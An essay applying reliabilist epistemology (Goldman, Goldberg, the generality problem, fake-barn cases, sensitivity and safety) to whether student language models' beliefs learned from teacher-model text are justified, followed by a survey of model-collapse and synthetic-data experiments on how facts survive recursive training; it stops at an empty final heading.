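Suppose a visitor reads on a plaque that a bridge was built in 1874, remembers the date, and works out a week later that the bridge was 26 years old in 1900. The visitor's belief about the date is justified because eyesight is reliable. Memory and arithmetic are conditionally reliable, meaning that they usually produce true beliefs when they start from true ones, so the belief about the bridge's age is justified too.

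A belief's justification thus depends on its history as well as the believer's present state, so a belief about Lincoln's birth year can stay justified after the believer has forgotten the evidence. Two students with identical weights could also differ in justification, just as they could differ in knowledge on Goldman's earlier causal theory. Goldman contrasts this kind of justification with a weaker status he calls terminal-phase reliabilism, which applies to a person who reasons impeccably from unjustified beliefs. That person has done as well as anyone could expect, but Goldman thinks the weaker status is less closely related to knowledge, which requires a sound history all the way back. A student that learned perfectly from a careless teacher would have only the weaker status.

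Training is at best conditionally reliable. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims about Roman concrete and cake temperatures, and the models then used those claims much as they would use true ones. So training itself does little to favor truth, at least when a claim is plausible. Suppose a student forms one belief from each statement it trains on, and that belief is true for 95 per cent of the true statements and none of the false ones. If every statement is true, 95 per cent of the resulting beliefs are true. If half the statements are false, only 47.5 per cent are, even though the student and the algorithm are the same.

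Goldman's clauses don't quite fit this case. The sentences in the article aren't the student's beliefs, so by his definition training takes no beliefs as inputs. The base clause then requires training to be reliable outright, and it is reliable only if the text is mostly true. If we instead treat training as a process like memory, the recursive clause requires the inputs to be justified. Either way, whether the student's beliefs are justified depends on the teacher's text.

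Developers choose that text, which raises the question of whether a process still counts as reliable when someone has arranged for it to succeed. Goldman imagines a benevolent demon who arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually comes true. One of his replies is that a process confers justification only if it would succeed in an environment that nobody had arranged to fit the beliefs. A developer who filters a training corpus for accuracy is selecting text that matches the world, not changing the world to match beliefs as the demon does. Schools also select accurate textbooks, and this doesn't make their pupils' beliefs less justified.

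### Whether the process includes the teacher

The teacher's reliability may have no bearing on the student's justification, because the teacher is a separate system. Goldman noticed the same difficulty with people, whose beliefs often have causes partly outside them. He had to decide whether those outside events are part of the process that forms the belief. He chose, "with some hesitation", to count only events within the believer's nervous system, because justification seems to depend on how well someone deals with the information they receive.

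Sanford Goldberg's book *Relying on Others* (2010) argues that when a belief comes from testimony, the process that produces it includes the processes in the speaker's mind that produced the testimony. Goldberg compares a hearer who believes a sincere, competent speaker with one who believes a liar who has accidentally told the truth. Only the first hearer gains knowledge. On Goldberg's account, the second hearer's belief is unreliably formed because of how the liar produced the testimony, even though nothing went wrong in the hearer's own head. Anna-Sara Malmgren, in a review for *Mind*, and Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, both explain his case in detail before objecting to it.

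Goldberg supports this by comparing testimony with memory. In both, unreliable input leads to unreliable output, so even a perfect memory can't make up for an unreliable process that produced the original belief. He also describes a speaker who glances at a familiar object that is partly hidden, some way off and in poor light. The speaker identifies it correctly and says so sincerely, but the identification wasn't quite reliable enough to be knowledge. Goldberg thinks the hearer doesn't know what the object is either. Since no strange coincidence made the belief true, he concludes that the hearer must lack justification because of the speaker's glance.

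Goldberg's proposal, applied to Mill Bridge, counts the teacher's recall as part of the process that produces the student's answer. If the teacher recalls such dates correctly 70 per cent of the time and the student learns 95 per cent of the correct ones, the whole process gets about two-thirds of the dates right. If the teacher only guessed the date, the guess is part of the process and the student's belief is unjustified. By the same reasoning, the process extends back through the website volunteer to the reporter. If the teacher had the page in view, it would contribute only its copying, and the reliability of the process would depend mostly on the volunteer.

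Someone who doubts that the teacher model has a mind may also doubt that it can testify. Kourken Michaelian argues for extending the belief-forming process to include non-human resources when people depend on them roughly as they depend on speakers. If he is right about people, the same could hold for a student model's dependence on its teacher, whether or not the teacher believes anything.

Gerken objects that memory and testimony differ importantly. A woman who remembers a belief she formed carelessly was careless herself, but a hearer who trusts an unreliable speaker, with no sign that something is wrong, hasn't done anything unreliable. Gerken also thinks Goldberg's account of dependence is too broad. It includes any process whose reliability depends on inputs from another cognitive process. Visual beliefs depend in this way on earlier stages of visual processing, so the account would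 also cover perception, which Goldberg wants to keep distinct from testimony.

It isn't clear why Goldberg's process should include the minds of speakers but not those of people whose actions we draw conclusions from. In one of Malmgren's examples, she sees someone sprinting away from a beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming. Her belief is only as reliable as the runner's, although the runner told her nothing. In another, an archaeologist finds tunnels under a village and infers that neighboring tribes used to attack it. That inference likewise depends on what the builders believed. Similarly, a student model that picked up a trait from a teacher model's lists of numbers would depend on the teacher's internal states, without any testimony from the teacher.

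A case from Frederick Schmitt also favors assessing justification by the hearer's reliability alone, not the speaker's. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and says the patient has it. In a second version, the doctor only appears to test thoroughly and is guessing. Schmitt thinks the patient is equally justified in both. Gerken can explain this without ignoring the rest of society, because accepting what doctors say about medical matters is reliable wherever doctors are mostly right. The patient whose doctor guessed lacks knowledge but is still justified. In *Testimonial reliance*, Goldberg (2024) still argues that individualist theories like this can't represent important features of a hearer's reliance on a speaker.

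On Gerken's approach, the student whose teacher remembered the date and the student whose teacher guessed it could be equally justified, if texts like the article are usually right. But the student's justification then depends on the rest of the corpus. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, describes a man called Fred who believes everything anyone tells him. A natural criticism is that this policy is too risky to justify his beliefs, because it has no safeguard against falsehood. A student trained on plausible text is rather like Fred. If there is a safeguard, it is usually the developer's filter, and anyone assessing the student alone has to leave the filter out.

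The two sides may disagree less about knowledge than about justification. They can agree that a student model doesn't know a date its teacher guessed, but disagree over whether its belief was unjustified or merely unlucky. The case for drawing the boundary of justification at the individual, as Goldman does, is weaker for models than for people. Malmgren finds that boundary intuitive because justification seems connected with how a rational agent handles the information it receives. A student model doesn't choose its training text, and during training it has little opportunity to handle a plausible sentence well or badly.

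### Which process is the relevant one

Counting the teacher as part of the process doesn't settle how reliable the process is. Suppose the teacher writes 1,000 statements from memory. Of these, 900 concern common matters, which appeared often in its training data, and 894 of those are true. The other 100 concern rare matters, and 76 of those are true. The opening of Mill Bridge is a rare matter.

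| Description of the process | True statements | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing statements from memory | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
| Writing about common matters from memory | 894 of 900 | 99.3% |
| Writing about rare matters from memory | 76 of 100 | 76% |

The process that produced the student's belief about the bridge's date fits both the broader description, which has a reliability of 97 per cent, and the narrower one, which has a reliability of 76 per cent. If justification requires, say, 90 per cent reliability, the belief is justified under the broader description but not under the narrower one, although nothing about the teacher, the article or the student has changed.

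Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) illustrates it with Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief belongs to many types, including visual processes, indoor processes, tree-identifying processes, and processes of classifying trees behind a solid obstruction, in this case glass. These types differ widely in reliability. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts. The rule for choosing the type, they say, must be principled, give plausible verdicts, and stay true to reliabilism, so it can't pick types such as "belief based on adequate evidence". They examine the existing proposals and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

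Goldman raised the problem himself and suggested that the relevant processes are neutral about content. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, believing whatever the Pope asserts would be a perfectly reliable process, and Goldman thinks such beliefs still wouldn't be justified. The restriction rules out "writing statements about bridges" as a relevant process. But rarity depends on how often the training data mentioned something, whatever the subject, so the restriction doesn't settle whether the relevant figure is 97 or 76 per cent.

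Another proposal groups together beliefs that are equally general. Conee and Feldman reply that "this is a giraffe" and "this is a crocodile" are equally general, but most people can recognize a giraffe and many would mistake an alligator for a crocodile. Similarly, a belief about the year a famous war began is no more general than a belief about the year Mill Bridge opened, but the teacher is much more likely to be right about the war.

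William Alston suggested that psychology could identify the right type, because only one corresponds to the mental function actually at work. Conee and Feldman compare this to asking which process brought a pot of water to the boil. "Boiling water at sea level", "boiling water" and "boiling a liquid" all describe what physically happened. A researcher explaining how the teacher produces statements might describe a single mechanism of recall, which gives a rate of 97 per cent. A researcher explaining its mistakes would mention how rare a fact is, since Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found that models could state facts from further back when people had written more about that kind of fact. But "rare" has no natural cutoff, so it could mean ten mentions in the training data or a hundred, and each choice would give a different rate.

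Making the types as specific as possible, so that each includes only cases with the same causal details and the same resulting belief, would avoid the need to choose, but it can make a lucky belief count as justified. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and announces that it is an elm. If only elm leaves have that number of notches, his process is perfectly reliable. Under the same rule, each of the teacher's statements could have its own type. If only actual results count, 970 types would be 100 per cent reliable and 30 would be 0 per cent, so a statement would be justified exactly when it was true.

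Juan Comesaña tried to solve the generality problem by appealing to what a belief is based on. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* explains his argument that any account of basing also gives reliabilists their relevant type, which is believing a particular claim on particular evidence. If the article is the student's evidence, the type is believing, on the strength of such an article, that Mill Bridge opened in 1874. This raises a problem close to the one with very specific types. The bridge did open in 1874, so this type can't produce a false belief unless we count situations in which it opened in some other year.

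James Beebe's 2004 statistical solution seems better suited to the teacher. Roughly, one keeps dividing a type until further division no longer changes the rate of truth. Common and rare matters have different rates, so the right figure for the bridge is 76 per cent, not 97. But suppose 40 of the rare statements are dates and only 22 of those are true. The rate is then 55 per cent for rare dates and 90 per cent for the other rare statements. Critics have objected that one can go on finding relevant differences until every class contains only truths or only falsehoods.

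Mark Heller argued that no general rule is necessary because context determines what "reliable" means. A developer deciding whether to buy all 1,000 statements has good reason to ask about the 97 per cent, while a historian checking the bridge has good reason to ask about the 76 per cent. Conee and Feldman reply that most people who say that somebody knows something have no particular process in mind, and some have the wrong one. A witness may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse when she actually recognized its song, and whether she knows depends on how she recognized it, not on what the witness thinks. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats how often people agree in their judgments of reliability as an empirical part of the issue. If most people given the teacher's record judged its reliability by its record on rare matters, that would at least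 show that ordinary judgments of reliability aren't arbitrary.

Michael Bishop, in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, not only reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that there is a problem specific to process reliabilism and disputes Bishop's examples. Either way, a user who wants to know how far to trust the date the student gives has to decide which of the teacher's other statements are comparable.

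None of these answers yields a single correct figure, but there is good reason to reject 97 per cent. Suppose the teacher had written 9,900 statements about common matters instead of 900, with the same proportion true, and the same 100 about rare matters. Then 9,910 of its 10,000 statements would be true, and the broad process would be 99.1 per cent reliable. On that measure, the student's belief about Mill Bridge would become better justified because the teacher had written more about famous battles and capital cities, which is absurd.

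Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models don't understand the grounds for what they produce but do reliably transmit information whose grounds people have already established. That may be right for common subjects, but a model's overall reliability is very weak evidence that it is right about an obscure one, such as a little-known bridge.

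### A true statement among fabricated ones

Suppose a student model trains on 100 of a teacher model's statements about obscure subjects. The teacher recalled 76 of them correctly and made up the other 24, and the student learns the made-up statements as readily as the correct ones. One of the 76 gives the date of Mill Bridge. Even if a reliabilist accepted this process as reliable enough for justification, the student might still be right about the date only by luck.

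Goldman's best-known example of this kind of luck appears in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the country with his son, naming things they see. He sees a barn in good light and says, "That's a barn." He is right, but he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, though he hasn't come across any yet. Goldman thinks we would be strongly inclined to deny that Henry knows it is a barn.

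Goldman's explanation is that people know something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant situation in which their belief would be false. Somebody could have built a fake barn anywhere, but the facades make the possibility that this barn is fake relevant. Goldman asks whether it would still be relevant if the only facades were in Sweden, and leaves the question open. He is attracted to the view that the answer depends on both Henry's circumstances and what the person judging him has in mind.

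By this standard, the student seems to lack knowledge. It can't tell which statements the teacher recalled and which it made up, and nearly one in four is made up. If the made-up statements were in another company's dataset that the student had never trained on, they would be more like the facades in Sweden. In practice, it is hard to say which made-up statements are close enough to matter, because developers mix and shuffle data from many files before training, so the student has no basis for treating the 100 statements as a group.

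Philosophers have tried to make the idea of luck more exact. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed a condition now called sensitivity:

If p were false, S would not believe p by the method S actually used.

Henry fails this test because, if the object in front of him weren't a barn, it would probably be a facade, and he would still call it a barn. The student passes because, if Mill Bridge had opened in 1876, the newspaper would presumably have reported that year, the website would have repeated it, and the teacher, whose recall worked for this date, would have written it too. Even if the teacher's recall had failed, it would probably have produced a year other than 1874. The 24 fabrications are about other things, so they make no difference.

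A file with fabricated statements therefore isn't quite like Henry's district. A fake barn looks just like a real one, but a made-up date usually differs from the true one. If the teacher had guessed "1874", the student would fail Nozick's test, because the guess would have been the same whatever year the bridge opened.

Nozick added that S must still believe p in slightly different situations where p is true. A student that trained on one article might fail this condition. If a different order of training could have left it with no belief about the bridge, then it learned the date by a kind of luck.

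Safety turns the question around by asking whether someone who believes something could easily have been wrong. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, splits it into two conditions. They concern nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone:

1. In every nearby world where S forms the belief that p in the same way, p is true.
2. In every nearby world where S forms a different belief q in the same way, q is true.

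Condition 1 is very easy to meet when a fact couldn't easily have been otherwise. Horvath's example is the belief that there is carbon on earth. Human bodies are about 20 per cent carbon, so nobody could easily hold this belief falsely, however foolish their reasons. He therefore adds condition 2. The year Mill Bridge opened is a similar case, unless the opening was nearly delayed until 1875. Even a student whose teacher guessed "1874" would meet condition 1, because the bridge opened in 1874 in all nearby worlds. Condition 2 rules out that student, because the teacher could easily have guessed another year. But it also rules out the student whose teacher remembered the date, since that student formed 24 false beliefs in the same way.

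| Where the student's "1874" came from | Sensitivity | Safety, condition 1 | Safety, condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher copied it from the page; every statement in the file is true | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Teacher recalled it; 24 other statements in the file are fabricated | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Teacher guessed it; 24 other statements in the file are fabricated | Fails | Passes | Fails |

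The table assumes that the original page was sound and that all training on a file counts as forming beliefs in the same way. These assumptions make condition 2 very strict. A student trained only on the 900 statements about common matters wouldn't know any of them, because six are false. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn anything from a newspaper with a single mistake in it. One can relax the condition to most nearby worlds, or describe the way of forming beliefs more narrowly, for example as learning dates that the teacher really remembered. Under that narrower description, the student would know when Mill Bridge opened, but choosing it brings back the generality problem.

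Sensitivity has a different weakness, which Saul Kripke showed with a variation on the barn case. Suppose nobody in the district can build a fake red barn, and Henry sees a real red one. His belief that there is a red barn in front of him is sensitive, but his belief that there is a barn isn't. A teacher could create the same situation. Suppose it often invents stone bridges for towns it has little information about but never invents iron ones, and it correctly writes that a certain town has an iron bridge. If the town had no iron bridge, the student wouldn't believe it had one. If the town had no bridge at all, the teacher might have invented a stone one, and the student would still believe the town had a bridge. So by Nozick's test, the student could know that the town has an iron bridge without knowing that it has a bridge, which makes it hard to rely on sensitivity alone.

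### Whether Henry knows after all

Gerken uses the barn case to show how reliabilists can separate justification from knowledge. Recognizing barns by sight is generally reliable, so Henry's belief that he sees a barn is justified, but the method is unreliable in this district, so he doesn't know that he sees one. A reliabilist could likewise say that a student model that usually trains on accurate text, but happens to train on one bad file, has justification without knowledge for what it learns from that file.

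Not everyone agrees that Henry lacks knowledge. Ernest Sosa credits him with a basic kind, which Sosa calls animal knowledge, because Henry is right as a result of using his good eyesight on a real barn. Henry still lacks what Sosa calls reflective knowledge. In 2005 Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne described a long series of variations on the example, in which small changes to the number or position of the fakes seem to change whether Henry knows. In 2014 David Colaço and colleagues put barn cases to members of the public. Participants were less willing to say that the driver knew than in ordinary cases, but on the whole they still said it, and adding more fakes made no difference.

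If these doubts are right, the student may still know a date that its teacher remembered correctly, even if there are a few fabrications elsewhere in the file. But Sosa's reason for crediting Henry is harder to apply to the student. Henry is right because of his own eyesight, while the student is right in large part because of the teacher's recall, and it would have learned a made-up date just as well.

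Henry also hasn't made any mistakes yet. He has just entered the district, and the one barn he has identified is real. The student has already accepted 24 fabrications, so it is more like a driver who has spent an hour in the district calling every facade a barn before reaching the real one. Someone could think that Goldman's Henry knows he is seeing a barn and still deny that this driver does.

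## What experiments show about facts passed from model to model

The last few examples used made-up rates, such as a teacher getting 76 of 100 statements about rare matters right. Whether a real student's beliefs are reliable depends on the real rates. Researchers have begun to measure how well facts survive when models train on each other's text. In some experiments the later models end up writing gibberish, and in others a student recalls facts better because a teacher rewrote them. Most of the studies used small models, and several didn't measure facts.

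### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* on sequences of models in which each model, called a generation, trains on text from the one before it. Later generations lost rare content first, and their output became increasingly narrow. The researchers called this model collapse. Xie and Hu trace it to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. A finite sample of text misses some rare items, a model of limited size can't represent the original text exactly, and the training procedure adds errors of its own.

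The first kind is the easiest to calculate. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied very simple models, including one that only counts words and then writes new text by drawing words at random in the same proportions. If a rare word occurred λ times in the original text, the probability that it survives k rounds is approximately

1 − e^(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ)

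A word that occurred once has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and one that occurred ten times has about an 82 per cent chance. Once a word is missing from one generation's text, no later generation can recover it. Suresh and colleagues concluded that frequent words would take a very long time to disappear. That is reassuring about common facts, but not about a date that appeared in only one article.

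Experiments with language models usually report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a test text. A perplexity of 30 means the model predicts about as well as if it had narrowed each next token to 30 equally likely candidates. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained ten generations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, starting from Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 30.9 to 208. When a tenth of each generation's training text was real, perplexity ended at 29.7.

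In the run without real text, perplexity first improved, to 23.0 in the second generation, although the model's predictions were already becoming less varied. A developer who checked only perplexity would have thought training was going well. Perplexity is an even poorer guide to what a model knows about Mill Bridge, because obscure dates make up so few of the tokens in any test text that a model could forget all of them and score almost as well.

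### Keeping the real data

In the setup that made collapse famous, each generation's text replaces the text before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares this with accumulation, in which developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. The comparison is exact for linear regression, where a model estimates d quantities from T noisy data points per round. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the error after n rounds of replacement is

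[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × n

and the error after n rounds of accumulation is

[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The squared error grows without limit if each round's data replace the earlier data, but it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value if the data accumulate. In the tenth round of accumulation, only a tenth of the data are new, so their noise moves the estimate a tenth as far as it would if they were used alone, and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

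Some researchers doubt that accumulating data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that it only delays collapse, and another result that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated data still does worse than one trained on real data alone. Some of this disagreement seems to be about what "collapse" means, since an error that levels off at a higher value can count as a success or a failure.

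Real developers probably do something in between. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) examined published accounts of how the Llama, GPT and Phi models were trained and concluded that developers reuse some old data, add newly collected text, and train on a sample of the whole. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues' 2025 review of research on collapse for the view that complete replacement is an impractical setting.

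Keeping real data protects only the facts that those data contain. If a developer had kept a copy of the history page, every later model could train on it directly. In the Mill Bridge example nobody did, and a trillion tokens of other human writing won't restore the date. Accumulation could still help modestly if developers keep the teacher's article, because a fifth or tenth generation could then train on it too, and the date wouldn't have to pass through all the models in between.

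### Two thousand invented people

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a reliabilist needs. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and used 16 templates to produce sentences such as "X lives in Y". In a full set of this fresh text, the 200 most prominent people appear hundreds of times each, the next 800 a few times, and the last 1,000 about once, which is roughly Mill Bridge's position.

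The model was OPT-125m, tiny by current standards. Each generation trained on a mix of fresh sentences and text that the previous generation had generated from memory. Le ran ten generations, then had the models complete phrases such as "X lives in" and took the most probable of the 50 cities as the answer. In one design, every generation started again from OPT's pretrained weights, which contain nothing about these people. In the other, each generation continued from the previous generation's weights. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over generations 6 to 10 and three runs.

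| Share of fresh text | Starting again from pretrained weights | Continuing from previous weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

Models trained only on fresh text scored 55 per cent. Replacing 70 per cent of the fresh text with a previous model's writing reduced a new model's correct answers by about two-thirds. Accuracy on the 200 most prominent people barely declined. If the models with 30 per cent fresh text got all 200 of them right, those would make up more than half of their roughly 380 correct answers, and the models would have been right about only one in ten of the other people.

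The second design did better because each generation added what it had just learned to what it already held. A student from a different developer doesn't inherit its teacher's weights, so the first design matches the Mill Bridge chain more closely.

Le describes the loss with a simple model. Let φ be the probability that the fresh text supplies a fact, and σ the probability that the previous generation passes it on if the fresh text doesn't. The share of facts that the sequence of models holds then settles at

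φ / [1 − (1 − φ)σ]

With φ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the share settles at about 0.18. Without fresh text, φ is 0 and the share shrinks to zero unless copying is perfect, as in the calculations for a single line of witnesses. φ is 0 for Mill Bridge once the newspaper and the page are gone.

Pretraining can make up for some kinds of loss. When Le trained OPT-125m on its own Wikipedia-style output for ten generations, restarting each time from the pretrained weights, the training text kept 59 per cent of its rare words. Random sampling from the word counts alone would have kept 33 per cent. The model probably kept reintroducing words it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining could restore facts about a well-known event in the same way, but not about a bridge that only one article mentions.

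Le counted the most probable city as the model's answer even if the model had hardly any preference, so the 19 per cent is not a measure of the model's reliability. Suppose a model had real beliefs about only 400 of the 2,000 people and was right about 350 of them. Guessing among 50 cities for the other 1,600 would give about 32 more correct answers. The model would then score about 382 out of 2,000, or 19 per cent, although 87.5 per cent of its beliefs were true. A model with few beliefs can therefore get the same score as one with unreliable beliefs, and only the second is a problem for reliabilists.

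Le also let the facts change. When each person had a 40 per cent chance of moving between generations and 30 per cent of the text was fresh, models that restarted from the pretrained weights named a former city for 8 per cent of the people, compared with 21 per cent for models that continued from earlier weights. These answers accurately repeat facts that used to be true. Such errors can occur with facts that change, such as who owns a bridge, but not with fixed ones, such as the year it opened.

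Models may also reduce the supply of fresh facts, because people who can ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves and write down its answers instead. In Le's mathematical analysis, if the effort of finding out equals a fraction c of the right answer's value for everyone, the model's accuracy settles at 1 − c, because people keep asking it until checking for themselves is just as worthwhile. Le tested this only in simulations, and it assumes that people judge the model's accuracy well, which seems optimistic for obscure facts.

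### Wrong answers in good English

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, use the term "knowledge collapse" for a decline in which a model gets more facts wrong but still writes fluently. They repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on mixtures of Wikipedia passages and continuations that the previous generation had written. They tried mixtures with 25, 50 and 100 per cent synthetic text. To test factual accuracy, they used 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. They divide the decline into three stages:

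- *Stage A, knowledge preservation.* The model follows instructions and its answers are reliable.
- *Stage B, knowledge collapse.* The model still answers in the right format, often with high confidence, but more of its answers are wrong.
- *Stage C, instruction-following collapse.* Accuracy falls to about the level of chance and the text stops making sense.

One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. When 25 per cent of the training text was synthetic, the fourth generation chose the correct option, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.945, but the sixth chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936. When all the training text was synthetic, the tenth generation answered with long, repetitive gibberish. The gibberish is less dangerous to users because they can see that something has gone wrong.

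The format of the question affected how quickly accuracy fell. On US history, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but not until the eighth with only an instruction to give a short answer. The subject of the training text had a larger effect. On questions about world religions, accuracy fell by about 0.008 per generation with training on general Wikipedia text and by about 0.0005 with training on text about religion.

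The exact speeds may not be reliable, because the paper defines the synthetic share one way in its main text and the opposite way in its appendix. Also, on the question about Spain, the run with 100 per cent synthetic text already gives a wrong answer at generation 0, although all runs were supposed to start from the same unmodified model.

Keisha and colleagues measured how training on synthetic text damages the facts a model has already learned, rather than how facts pass from one model to another. Gemma had presumably learned most of the tested facts in its original training, and the Wikipedia continuations weren't meant to teach them. This damage is a separate danger for the student in the bridge example, which could learn "1874" from a good article and later lose it by training on poor text about other things. The questions also listed the possible answers, even in the short-answer format.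 Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found that models can recognize facts they can no longer state, so a test without options would probably have shown lower accuracy.

Models can decline over generations even when the source text is in their input. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used 5,000 medical research questions, each with a passage to answer it from. They trained a model on human answers, had it write new answers with the passages in its input, trained the next generation on those, and repeated this until they had three generations after the first. For comparison, they trained every generation of a second sequence of models on the human answers.

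Bhandari and Lingthep then checked how many of the diseases and chemicals named in the models' answers also appeared in the passages. In the larger of their two models (3 billion parameters), the average share fell by 24 percentage points over the three generations, while in the comparison models it rose by about 9 points. The answers also grew from 42 words to 60. A disease that isn't in the passage may still be a correct answer, and they ran each experiment only twice, so they don't claim to have measured false medical statements.

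The passages never changed, so the models must have become worse at using them. This risk arises when the model doing the rewriting was itself trained on earlier rewritings. A developer who has an existing model rewrite web pages once, as in the pipelines behind most synthetic data, doesn't face quite the same risk.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Text can also change without further training when models process it repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 150 short documents each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They had a model translate each document from English into another language and back for 100 rounds, starting each round with the previous result. To measure factual loss, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the individual claims in each version with the original text.

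The loss was small through French and much larger through Thai. On the news articles, the factual score's average slope per step was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai for Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.007 and −0.038 for Mistral-7B. These slopes are useful for comparing the languages, but they can't all be the loss in every one of the 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models did worse with Thai because they had trained on less of it.

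In one of the news stories, slabs fell off a lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000, and the driver was fined. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story had become one in which a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

The figure 50,000 survived all hundred rounds, but what it referred to changed from the value of a car to the amount of a fine and then to a compensation payment. A check for the number alone would have missed this. Similarly, "1874" might survive many rewritings but end up as the year the town's station opened.

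The loss depended heavily on how the model chose its words. At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always picks the most probable token, factual accuracy through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At higher temperatures it kept falling. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found a likely reason when they had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. A model that always picked the most probable token soon settled into a cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Once a text is in such a cycle, further rounds can't lose anything more. Models that sampled at random usually kept producing new sentences for much longer. They measured changes in wording and meaning and didn't check facts against a source, but their result supports Hume's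 suggestion that a tenth copying needn't be as risky as the first.

More complicated chains lost facts quickly. Mohamed and colleagues sent documents through four languages in each round, choosing between two models at random for each translation. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, the factual score had fallen to 0.054.

Neither experiment involved training a model. At every step the model had the previous version in its input, so it never had to remember anything. The results therefore apply to the part of the Mill Bridge chain where a model rewrites a text it can see, but they don't show whether a student learns the date or a teacher can recall it. The experiments also used far more rewritings than the pipelines developers describe, in which a text usually passes through one or two models before a student trains on it.

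### Whether several models do better than one

Different models might correct each other's mistakes. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. They trained each copy on its share, pooled the text that the copies wrote, and divided it again for the next round.

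A single model did best at first because it trained on all the text instead of a share of it. But its perplexity then rose quickly, and the group of four had the best average perplexity over ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Larger single models collapsed faster, so the advantage of using several models grew with model size.

Although the title mentions knowledge, Hodel and West measured perplexity, so their results don't show that the groups kept more facts. Their models also generated text in every round by continuing passages from the original Wikipedia text, so some human writing kept guiding the output. A chain of models that has lost its source might not have that guidance.

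Vu and colleagues studied developers who each have some private data and all train on a shared pool that includes one another's output. They found, both in theory and in experiments with language models, that a model can learn something from the pool that only another developer's private data contained, and that the models also become more alike. If one developer had bought the newspaper's archive before it disappeared, other developers' models could learn about Mill Bridge from text written by that developer's model. But if those models then agreed on 1874, they would still count as only one source.

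### When rewriting helps a student

In other experiments, training on a model's text makes a student better at recalling facts. In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model, training on rephrased versions of a text gave better results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, than training on the same text many times. In synthetic continued pretraining, a teacher writes a large amount of new text about a small collection of documents, and a student that has already had its main training then trains on that text. This can also help the student answer questions about the documents when they aren't in its prompt.

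The usual explanation is that a model trained repeatedly on the same sentence learns to complete that sentence, while a model trained on many versions learns something it can use in other contexts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after twenty successive rounds of training on new facts, a model often could no longer state the earlier ones. When it had learned the forgotten facts from a repeated statement, 68.8 per cent of its wrong answers about them contained content from a fact it had learned later. The figure was 1 per cent for facts learned from varied examples, although only three of those had been forgotten. A student trained on one repeated sentence about Mill Bridge might therefore answer with the opening year of another bridge.

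Rephrasing the history page adds no information about the bridge, but it makes the student more likely to learn the page's contents. Suppose a teacher writes 100 statements from memory and 76 are true. If rewording them raises the share that the student learns from half to nine-tenths, the student ends up with 90 beliefs instead of 50. About 76 per cent of them are still true, assuming that it learns false statements as readily as true ones. A model can therefore score higher on a test such as SimpleQA because it recalls more, without the score showing how much more reliable its beliefs are, if at all.

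A teacher model can also add mistakes while it rewrites. In *It's All Training*, the PleIAs researchers criticize EntiGraph, a method for synthetic continued pretraining, because the text it generates about relations between people, places and other things can include claims that aren't in the source. They expected their own models to make fewer false statements because they tied every fact they wanted the models to memorize to a real Wikipedia passage. They also included examples of caution in the training text, so that a student model unsure of a date might give the right century instead of the wrong year.

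### Why the results differ

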